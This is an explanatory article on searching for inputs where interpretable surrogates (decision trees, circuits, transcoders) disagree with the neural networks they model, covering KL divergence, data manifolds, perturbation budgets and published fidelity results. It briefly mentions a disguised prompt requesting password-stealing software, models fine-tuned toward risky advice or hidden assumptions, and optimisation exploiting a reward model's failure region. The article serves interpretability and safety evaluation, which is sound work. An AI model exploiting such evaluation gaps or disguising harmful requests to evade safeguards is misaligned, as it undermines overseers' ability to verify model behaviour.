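# Restricting the search for surrogate–network disagreements to realistic inputs

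## What is a disagreement search, and why restrict it?

A trained neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights, and people cannot tell how it will behave by reading them. Researchers therefore build a surrogate to study in its place, which is a simpler or more interpretable model that takes the same inputs and gives roughly the same outputs. The original network is called the source network. Conclusions about the source network drawn from the surrogate depend on the two behaving alike. A disagreement search tests whether they do by looking, usually through optimisation, for inputs on which their outputs differ as much as possible.

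A simple model will almost always differ from a complicated one somewhere, so a search over all possible inputs usually finds a disagreement. But the input it finds is often one that no camera would record or user would type. This is a reason to restrict the search to realistic inputs, meaning those that could plausibly occur in the use that a claim about the network covers.

### The surrogates

Decision trees were an early choice. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach an answer, so a person can follow it from top to bottom. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a tree from the answers. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracted trees from any model that a user can run on chosen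 inputs. Its algorithm fits a probability distribution to the training data, samples new inputs from it, labels each one with the model's output, and uses the labels to choose the next question in the tree. A data scientist can then look for the model's defects by reading the tree. Reading a tree extracted from a model of diabetes risk turned up a mistaken causal pattern, which a physician confirmed.

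Such a tree is usually scored by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the source model over a stated set of inputs. For classification, Bastani and colleagues define this as the share of held-out test inputs on which the tree and the model give the same label. A high score does not establish their further claim that a tree which approximates the model well mirrors the model's computation. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between the ways the two models reach them. They were writing about collections of decision trees, but the distinction also applies to neural networks, where researchers call a surrogate mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs by the same steps as the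 source network.

Surrogates for language models usually reuse parts of the network itself. A circuit, for example, is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out some task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any small set of parts and links between them that, by itself, does the task nearly as well as the whole model or at least keeps much of its score. To run a circuit by itself, researchers must decide what to do with the rest of the network. A common method is activation patching, which replaces the contributions of the excluded parts with the values those parts produce when the network runs on a different, "corrupted" input. The circuit's output then depends on both the real input and the corrupted one.

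It also depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the connections that the discovery algorithm had picked, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The tester therefore has to specify exactly how the surrogate runs before a disagreement can be meaningful.

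A replacement model is the original network with some components swapped for more readable ones, usually transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe a transcoder as a wider substitute for an MLP layer (one of the blocks of simple neurons inside a language model) in which few units are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer version, whose units, or "features", each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

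To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the surrogate's outputs match the network's exactly, so a disagreement search on that prompt would find nothing. They test this local version by perturbing its internal features and checking whether the original network responds the same way.

### Measuring a disagreement

Let f(x) be the source network's output on an input x, s(x) the surrogate's output on the same input, and D(f(x), s(x)) a measure of how much the two outputs disagree. If both models output a decision, D can be 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they match. If both output a number, D can be the absolute difference.

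A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and there the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the source network assigns to output y, and q(y) the probability that the surrogate assigns to it. Then

D = KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ), with the sum running over all outputs y.

This quantity is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows large when the source network assigns substantial probability to an output and the surrogate assigns it almost none. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measure circuits this way, with the full model's distribution as p.

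The choice of measure changes what counts as a disagreement. Suppose there are two possible outputs, and the source network gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both models give the first output the higher probability, so the decision measure is 0, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 using natural logarithms. The KL divergence is also not symmetric, and swapping the two models changes it to about 0.31.

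Fidelity scores usually average some such measure over many inputs, and the average can be high even when the surrogate fails badly on a small share of them. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue for also looking at the worst cases, particularly if a safety guarantee is to rest on a circuit. They give the example of a reward model, the network that scores another model's behaviour during training. Suppose engineers use a circuit to guide an edit that brings the reward model closer to human values. Optimisation pressure may then push the model being trained into the region where the edit does not work. This scenario is speculative, as they acknowledge, but it relies on a familiar mechanism, in which optimising towards a rare failure makes it more frequent.

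### The search and its two restrictions

An unrestricted disagreement search solves

maximise D(f(x), s(x)) over all inputs x.

For an image network, "all inputs" means every possible grid of pixel values, and nearly all of those grids look like static. Real images fill only a small region of this input space. Researchers call that region the data manifold, and they call inputs inside it on-manifold and inputs outside it off-manifold.

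A free search tends to leave this region because people fit surrogates to the source network on data, or select them for their scores on data. Away from that data, nothing constrains the two functions to agree. Ameisen and colleagues note that even with zero error on the training distribution, their transcoder might have learned a fundamentally different function, with large errors elsewhere. Theoretical guarantees have the same limit. Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples their tree comes to agree with the tree that unlimited samples would produce, but the proof covers only inputs drawn from the distribution they fitted.

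*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, shows the divergence arising in training. Olah trained transcoders to copy a network that computes absolute values, and made one data point recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this point and produced its answer directly. The source network has no such feature and processes the point like any other. Memorising the point scored better under a training objective that rewards having few active features, and it did not worsen the fit to the data.

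An optimiser searching for disagreements moves towards the input with the largest gap between the surrogate and the network, even if the gap is modest for typical off-manifold inputs. That input is likely to be off the manifold, because there is far more room there than on it, and no training pressure.

There are two standard ways to hold the search back. A hard constraint limits it to a set R of acceptable inputs:

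maximise D(f(x), s(x)) over x in R.

R might contain every image within a small distance of some real photograph, or every sentence that fits a template. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) studies a related problem, finding a classifier's worst errors within a set of allowed changes to an input. It points out that a search that misses the true maximum gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The same is true of searching R for disagreements, so a search that finds no disagreement is weak evidence of agreement, even if R is well chosen.

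A penalty lets the search go anywhere but charges it for leaving:

maximise D(f(x), s(x)) − λ · U(x) over all x,

where U(x) measures how unrealistic x is and λ, a positive number, sets the price. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) describes a tool of this type called DAEGEN. It starts from a real input and makes changes by hill climbing, with two goals in one objective: a large distance between the outputs of the tested network and its surrogate, and a small distance between the new input and the original. In one driving example, an image very similar to the original has one network steering almost straight ahead and the other steering right. The surrogate in that work is a second neural network, with no claim to be interpretable, but the objective does not depend on that.

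Any solution to the penalised search also solves a constrained search in which R contains every input no more unrealistic than that solution. The reverse does not always hold. A penalty can also be hard to tune, because a large enough disagreement can outweigh any amount of unrealism.

### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows most of this. Researchers built it for a study of cross-layer transcoders. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network uses the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

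h₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), h₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), h₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

f(x) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 1)

If a and b differ, one of h₁ and h₂ is 1 and the other is 0; if a and b are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. The same goes for c and d. The sum of the hidden units is therefore the number of pairs that differ, and the final step lets through only a sum of 2.

Now take a surrogate, hand-built for illustration, that works as a lookup table. Four input patterns t make the expression true: (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The surrogate compares the input with each pattern and adds up the results:

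s(x) = Σ ReLU(t·x − 3), with the sum running over the four patterns.

Here t·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. An exact match gives 4, and every wrong sign lowers the total by 2, so only an exact match clears the threshold of 3. There are 16 valid inputs, and they fall into three groups:

| Valid inputs | How many | Sum of hidden units | f(x) | Largest t·x | s(x) |
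|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On valid inputs the fidelity is perfect, although the surrogate has no step at which it computes an XOR.

At the input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the network's first hidden unit is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, the others are 0, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. For the surrogate, the two patterns that begin (1, −1) give t·x = 3, the other two give −3, and none exceeds the threshold, so the output is 0. The network returns its value for "true" even though c and d are equal, because one pair with an oversized difference contributes as much to the sum as two ordinary pairs would. If anything, the surrogate's answer fits the Boolean rule better, but the surrogate is meant to match the network, and here it does not.

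The outputs of the network and the surrogate diverge gradually as the input moves away from a valid one. Along the line (1 + e, −1 − e, 1, 1), which starts at a valid input when e = 0, the network outputs 2e, while the surrogate outputs 0 until e reaches 0.5 and 4e − 2 after that.

| e | f(x) | s(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
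| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 | 18 |

So the gap is 2e up to e = 0.5, shrinks to zero at e = 1, and then grows without limit, with the surrogate now the higher of the two. An unrestricted search on these two functions therefore has no largest disagreement to find, and will keep reporting larger disagreements at more absurd inputs for as long as it runs.

With R set to the 16 valid inputs, the search finds no disagreement. If R also admits inputs in which each entry lies within r of a valid value, the largest gap is 2r, for any r up to 0.5. The penalty does worse here, because no setting of λ leads the search to the modest disagreement at e = 0.25, which is easy to find with the hard constraint. Let U(x) be the largest distance of any entry from its nearest valid value. With λ above 2, the search stays at the valid inputs and returns zero, and with λ below 2, it moves away from them without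 limit.

All of these results are correct, but they give very different impressions of the same surrogate. Which one matters depends on where the inputs come from. A value of 1.5 will never occur if a, b, c and d are the positions of four switches, but it might if they are voltages on noisy wires. The gap at (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1) is a failure of the surrogate only if that input lies in the domain where someone claimed the surrogate matches the network.

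## Do surrogates disagree with their networks on ordinary inputs?

The strictest way to keep a disagreement search realistic is to search only a fixed list of inputs, such as a dataset or the sentences that a template can produce. The tester runs the source network and the surrogate on each input and sorts the list by disagreement. The acceptable set R is the list itself. The top-ranked inputs are as realistic as the rest of the list, so a large disagreement on one of them is hard to dismiss.

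### Three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran this test on three circuits published by other researchers, each for a templated task. In the indirect-object task, the network has to finish a sentence that introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, but stops just before the recipient's name. In the greater-than task, it has to continue a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. In the docstring task, it reads a Python function with a half-finished description of its parameters and has to name the next parameter. The first two circuits come from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the third from a four-layer model without MLP layers.

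For each task, the two researchers drew 1,000 clean inputs, and 1,000 corrupted ones to supply the values outside the circuit. They computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. They then repeated this with matched pairs, in which the corrupted input shares more with the clean one, as in the original datasets.

| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
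|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The maximum divergence, 14.64, occurs on a sentence where Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. GPT-2 small strongly favours "Tiffany", but the circuit's top choice is "them". Assuming natural logarithms, a divergence this large means that the circuit gives "Tiffany" a probability below one in a million. In the corrupted sentence, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives away a drink, so "them" would be a sensible ending there. The corrupted input seems to be influencing the circuit's answer.

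The docstring circuit shows the same weakness more clearly. Seven of its ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to output "file" on these pairs, even though the clean function has no such parameter.

In the original indirect-object data, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the clean one and differed only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the places and objects differ too. They argue that this is fair because the published account of the circuit describes a mechanism for handling names, in which places and objects play no part. If that account is complete, swapping a basketball for a drink should make no difference. Their pairing is therefore a fair test of the explanation, but it is harsher than the conditions under which the discoverers used the circuit. It may also put the network into internal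 states that no single sentence would produce.

The matched results are therefore the stronger evidence. With matched pairs, the mean for the indirect-object task falls to about a ninth of its former value, but the maximum is still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the worst matched pairs, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The network predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The sentence is ordinary and comes from the same template that people used to find the circuit.

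The worst indirect-object cases seemed to involve romantic objects. Six of the ten worst free pairs feature a kiss or a necklace, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all four kiss pairs contain the same clean sentence and the single worst pair is about a basketball. A breakdown of the full million pairs by object supports the pattern. "Kiss" and "necklace" do especially badly in the highest percentiles, although some other objects and places do badly too. The proposed explanation is that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, but nobody has yet identified those components.

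The greater-than circuit did much better. Its worst free pairs combine a clean year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows almost any. This spreads out the circuit's probabilities and makes the KL divergence large, but the circuit's most likely answer still matches the network's in all ten of the worst cases. In the worst matched pair, the divergence is only 0.60, but the network's most likely answer is 30 and the circuit's is 21, both valid completions after 1520. Ranking these pairs by KL divergence would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by whether the most likely answer changes.

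### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar examples

The circuits failed on inputs from the templates that defined their tasks. A surrogate can also succeed on inputs like those used to build it but fail on different, equally ordinary ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

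Their first networks had two layers and learned to complete sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent one still open, and the second layer does this through attention. Each position has a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and it draws most of its information from the earlier positions whose keys best match its query.

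The surrogates simplified this step in three ways and left the rest of the network alone:

- Dimensionality reduction takes the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, finds the directions that account for most of their variation, and discards everything outside the first few.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones, computed from the same sequences.
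- One-hot attention uses no data. It puts all of the attention on the single best-matching position, where the original spreads it.

The test sets differed from the training data in a controlled way. One contained new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with different bracket types. Another contained only new patterns, and a third contained sentences nested more deeply than anything in training. Agreement meant that the surrogate and the network predicted the same closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back.

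On familiar patterns, reducing the network's keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four left its predictions almost unchanged. On new patterns, the original network remained nearly perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. An analyst who relied on the simplified network would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the network closely on every test except the deeper nesting, where the network was right about 75% of the time and the surrogate slightly more often. For safety work, overestimating the network's accuracy may be worse than underestimating it, because it hides a failure of the network.

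An appendix to Friedman and colleagues' paper suggests that the failures they describe as out of distribution also occur on typical sentences from the training distribution. When they drew fresh sentences from that distribution, almost all had new bracket patterns, because the number of possible patterns grows so quickly with length. The results were nearly identical to those on long sentences with new patterns. The surrogates did well on the set with familiar patterns, but those sentences were much shorter, none longer than 30 symbols.

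The errors seem to have arisen because the simplified keys and queries preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. As a result, attention tended to land an even number of positions away from the right bracket. Such coarse information is often enough on short, familiar sentences. Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, but it may not be sufficient, because a feature can matter a great deal for generalisation and still account for little of the variation that the method tries to preserve.

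A second experiment used four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java functions. The researchers made each surrogate by reducing the dimensions of one attention head's keys and queries. They then counted how often it matched the original network's predictions, using only the characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement did not fall on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other hints about which bracket comes next.

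The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such words, cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. A PHP function is an ordinary input to a code model, but it is difficult for the surrogate, which was fitted to Java. Checking that the inputs are realistic would not reveal this.

The models were small, and each surrogate simplified only one component. Friedman and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once could make the gaps larger.

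### Agreement rates of replacement models

Replacement models swap out far more of the network. The one Ameisen and colleagues built predicted the same top token as the original network only about half the time, partly because errors compound. Its transcoders learned from the original network's activations, but once they replace every MLP layer, each transcoder after the first receives activations that earlier ones have distorted.

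Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, report a much higher rate for a more modest kind of replacement. They studied what changes inside a language model when developers train it to reason at length before answering. Their target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their surrogate replaces each MLP layer of the target with the corresponding layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B plus a small transcoder, the adapter, which learns only the difference between the two layers. The surrogate keeps the target's attention layers, so most of it is no easier to read than the original.

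They compared top predictions over 5 million tokens of the target's own output:

| Model compared with the target | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Older model, unchanged | 39.2% |
| Target with the older model's MLP layers, no adapter | 28.5% |
| With adapter, 0.1 active features per layer and token | 13.6% |
| With adapter, 10 active features per layer and token | 9.2% |
| MLP layers fine-tuned directly to match the target | 8.5% |

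The last row is a rough floor for the error, since the adapters and the fine-tuned layers both learned from another model's reasoning transcripts and not from the target's own training data. An error of 9.2% is close to that floor. But most of the tokens are easy to predict. The model in the first row never received the reasoning training, yet it agrees with the target on about 61% of tokens, because in most places only one continuation is plausible. Agreement of 91% is a real improvement on 61%, but less impressive than it seems by itself.

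Later layers of a surrogate might learn to cancel the errors of earlier ones, so that its outputs match the target's even though its intermediate steps do not. Hu and colleagues also tested for this by replacing only the first few layers of the target, only the last few, or a single layer with adapter layers. If the surrogate relied on cancellation, these mixtures should have diverged from the target more than the complete surrogate did, but they always had a lower KL divergence. This was partly because training included a penalty on the output when activations pass from one model into the remaining layers of the other. An adapter trained without that penalty still had a low error in its internal activations, but its mixtures diverged from the target much more.

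*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user, reports an even higher rate of agreement. Its replacement models matched the originals' top token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. The test used 150 prompts at each model size, 50 for each of three memory operations, so each size had between two and four mismatches. Every prompt followed one of three fixed templates, and the test compared only one position, just after the start of a structured reply. Mao and colleagues do not specify whether this test left out the correction terms that they use when tracing circuits. If it included them, a match would be weak evidence of agreement, because those terms correct the replacement model's errors.

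The surrogates replace different amounts of the network, and the inputs range from deliberately hard tokens to a few templates, so the three rates of about 50%, 91% and 98% don't show that surrogates have improved.

### What an average leaves out

Surrogates disagree with their networks more often on some inputs than on others. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes a surrogate for a language model's final layer, which turns internal activations into scores for each token. On ordinary web text, the surrogate was more likely to preserve the original top token when that token had a large lead over the runner-up. Many easy tokens can therefore raise the average agreement while errors are concentrated where the lead is small, often at points where the text could continue in different ways.

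Small error rates also produce many disagreements over a long output. The reasoning model's answers on one mathematics benchmark ran to about 4,000 tokens, so at an error rate of 9.2%, the surrogate's top choice would differ from the target's at about 370 positions per answer. Most of these differences are probably harmless, since the surrogates produced coherent answers and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. However, readers cannot tell from the error rate alone which differences matter.

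How well a surrogate appears to match its network also depends on which average is used. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a surrogate by keeping only the most active of each MLP layer's own neurons and passing the result through one trained linear correction. This surrogate reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but when it was substituted into the model, the final predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's. Some of this advantage may come from the correction, whose training directly rewarded low KL.

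But the same surrogate was poor at representing specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit that best detected it and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated that unit most. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoders and almost never for neurons. Each such phrase is rare, so a surrogate could mishandle many of them with little effect on its average KL. Finding out whether it does would require testing it on those phrases.

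### Ranking real chat data by KL

Sorting by KL instead of averaging it finds the largest disagreements, but these may not be the interesting ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between pairs of language models using 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Besides their main methods, which summarise differences in words, they tried picking out the tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most in KL. This found points of strong disagreement, but the differences there were mostly in low-level formatting.

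Neither model in such a pair is a surrogate for the other, so the result applies to surrogates only by analogy, but the mechanism seems general. If one model is nearly certain to open a list with a dash and the other with an asterisk, the KL divergence is huge even though the difference is trivial.

Important differences can be rare. One model in the study was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The finding that it gives unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 3.4% of held-out prompts (17 of 500), while the finding that its answers are shorter applied to 82.6%. A person reading a ranked list of disagreements would need to look well past the most common kinds.

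### What selection can and cannot reach

When selecting inputs from data turns up a large disagreement, it shows that the surrogate fails on an input of the kind the claim covers. Selecting inputs from data can also support a limited guarantee about inputs that nobody tested. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples this takes. Suppose a tester draws 1,049 independent inputs, sorts them by KL, and reads off the value 99.5% of the way up the list. With a probability of at least 95%, that value is above the true 99th percentile for the whole distribution. For it to be too low, at least 99.5% of the sample would have to fall in a region that holds only 99% of the inputs, which is unlikely in a sample of this size. A guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin, takes 31,236 inputs.

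Their million pairs recombine the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, so they do not count as a million draws for this purpose. Similarly, 5 million tokens provide far fewer than 5 million independent tests. If the answers are 4,000 to 13,000 tokens long, as they were on the benchmarks, 5 million tokens make up about 400 to 1,250 answers.

A bound on the 99th percentile of disagreement also doesn't limit how large the disagreement can be on the worst 1% of inputs. For a network that processes a million requests a day, that is 10,000 requests. Random samples can also miss rare types of request. If a type makes up one in 100,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing an example.

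Some realistic inputs are missing from the list. The indirect-object data contains only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask how the circuit would handle a sentence in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb. New templates or synthetic sentences can widen the list, but only with the kinds of input that somebody thinks of. Kempf and colleagues had the same problem with a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Their main methods missed this assumption completely. Few of the 1,000 chat prompts could have revealed it, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

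Random samples of everyday text would also contain almost no prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards, although people trying to misuse a model do write them. Ameisen and colleagues traced one such prompt, a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and jumbled capitals. The model refused, but the transcoders accounted for so little of the activity on the scrambled words that the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

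## What does a limit on perturbation size achieve?

A list contains only the inputs that somebody collected or thought of. A perturbation budget lets the search also consider inputs that are not on the list but are close to one that is. The budget is a number ε, and the acceptable set R becomes the ball of all inputs within distance ε of a real input x₀.

The L-infinity distance between x and x₀ is the largest change to any single entry. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the search may change every pixel of an image, each by up to 0.1. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

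‖x − x₀‖₂ = √( Σ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² ), with the sum running over all entries i.

An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all entries, so the search can change many entries slightly or a few entries more. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an L2 budget of 0.15 on images of 60 × 60 pixels. That allows a change of 0.0025 to each of the 3,600 pixels, or 0.15 to a single pixel. When they doubled the resolution to 120 × 120, they also had to double the budget to allow the same change per pixel.

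### Climbing inside the ball

The usual search method is projected gradient ascent. Researchers mostly use it to find a classifier's errors, and they call it PGD, for projected gradient descent. Applied to disagreement, it works like this:

1. Start at the real input x₀, or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of D(f(x), s(x)) with respect to the input. This is the direction in which a small change to x raises the disagreement fastest.
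3. Take a step. Under an L2 budget, move a fixed length along the gradient. Under an L-infinity budget, move every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the step has left the ball, project back to the nearest point inside. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.10, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.63 goes back to 0.60. Under an L2 budget of 0.15, a total change of length 0.20 shrinks to three quarters of its size.
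5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the input with the largest disagreement.

Kindermans and Staats took 100 steps of length ε/25, enough to cross the ball twice.

Some details matter more for surrogates than for classifiers. If the surrogate matches the network exactly at x₀, the KL divergence there is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so the search needs a random start to move. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient doesn't show where the output changes, and the tester has to try many changes to the input instead. With a circuit, the tester must also hold the corrupted input fixed, or the search will vary two inputs at once.

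A disagreement is also hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation budget that produced it. In the Boolean example, for budgets up to 0.5, the largest gap was twice the budget.

### Why distance is a poor measure of realism

If a 60 × 60 image is black (0) except for a white (1) vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 120 pixels by 1, an L2 distance of about 11. The new image is just as realistic as the old one, but a search limited to an L2 distance of 0.15 cannot reach it. The same search can reach images covered in a faint, precisely arranged pattern that no camera would produce.

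Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) describe the geometry behind this in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*. Rotating an object or bending its joints moves its image along the data manifold, sometimes a long way. But the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel grids, so most directions lead off it immediately. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved for two-layer networks that this gap in dimension makes a network more vulnerable to off-manifold changes without reducing its accuracy on ordinary data. A test set would therefore not reveal the weakness.

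A tester can estimate how much of a search's movement is off the manifold. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes a method that projects the gradient onto component vectors extracted from the dataset and compares its length before and after. If most of the length disappears, the gradient points mainly off the manifold. The method is only approximate because it treats the manifold as flat, but a tester could apply it to the gradient of a disagreement.

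In tabular data, columns have different units, so a single budget makes sense only after rescaling, for instance by each column's standard deviation. Some columns hold categories, and changing "has diabetes" by 0.3 gives a value that no patient can have. Columns also depend on each other. Raising "years in current job" by 15 may be a modest change for some records, but it is unrealistic for a 20-year-old.

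In language models, a limit on the size of an input perturbation usually applies to embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. A small ball around one token's embedding often contains no other token, so the other points the search tries there don't correspond to any text. Replacing one word with another moves the input much further in embedding space, but may leave a natural sentence. Limiting the number of changed tokens is closer to what people mean by a small edit, although changing one word can still reverse a sentence's meaning or turn it into nonsense.

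### Errors on a manifold that researchers know exactly

A limit on perturbation size keeps the altered input close to the original but does not ensure that it is realistic. To study distance and realism separately, researchers need data whose manifold they know exactly, so two older experiments used synthetic data. Both looked for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and did not involve a surrogate.

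Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as Adversarial Spheres. The data manifold consists of the two spheres. Their search for adversarial examples rescaled the point to its original length after each step, so the point stayed on the sphere where it started.

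One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the search still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that this closeness is unavoidable. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

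Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a normal distribution. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million only raises it to about 0.23.

The proof depends only on how much of the sphere the errors cover, so it also applies to the points where a surrogate and its network disagree. On this sphere, a surrogate with 99% fidelity must have a disagreement within about 0.10 of a typical input, however its disagreements are distributed. In high dimensions, finding a disagreement close to a real input may therefore show little more than that fidelity is below 100%.

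Kindermans and Staats reached a more encouraging result with images of curves, which they called Squiggles. The network classifies each curve by whether it crosses itself. A program turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into 100 points along a curve and draws them. If the search changes the code instead of the pixels, every image it reaches is a genuine squiggle. The program also recomputes the correct answer each time, so changing the curve enough to change that answer does not count as a success for the search.

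They trained a standard image network on 66 million squiggles and compared the two searches:

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary test images) | 98.75% |
| Over pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Over latent codes, most effective of nine budgets | 94.8% |

Staying on the manifold cut the error rate from about 87% to about 5%. The remaining errors tended to be near the true boundary between the two classes, where a person would also struggle to see whether the curve crosses itself.

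The two budgets are in different units, so the comparison is not exact. Trying nine budgets for the codes makes it less likely that the search failed because its budget was too small. But accuracy rose again at the larger budgets, which shows a weakness in the search. A larger ball contains every input in the smaller ones, so true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the ball grows. The search must have missed errors in the larger balls, and the true worst-case accuracy is probably somewhat below 94.8%.

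The manifold's dimension may partly explain why errors lay close to most points on the spheres but to so few of the squiggles. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so staying on it removes only one direction of movement. A squiggle is determined by 100 points with two coordinates each, so the squiggles span at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600 pixels. Natural images are probably more like the squiggles in this respect, although nobody knows their manifold exactly. Using an approximation of it, Mahler and colleagues also found on-manifold images that fool a classifier, and could explain the mistakes in terms of changes that people understand.

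Judging from classifiers, a surrogate fitted to its network on real data should have most of its nearby disagreements off the manifold and a few on it. A surrogate that reuses parts of the network may copy some of the network's off-manifold behaviour, and so disagree with it less there.

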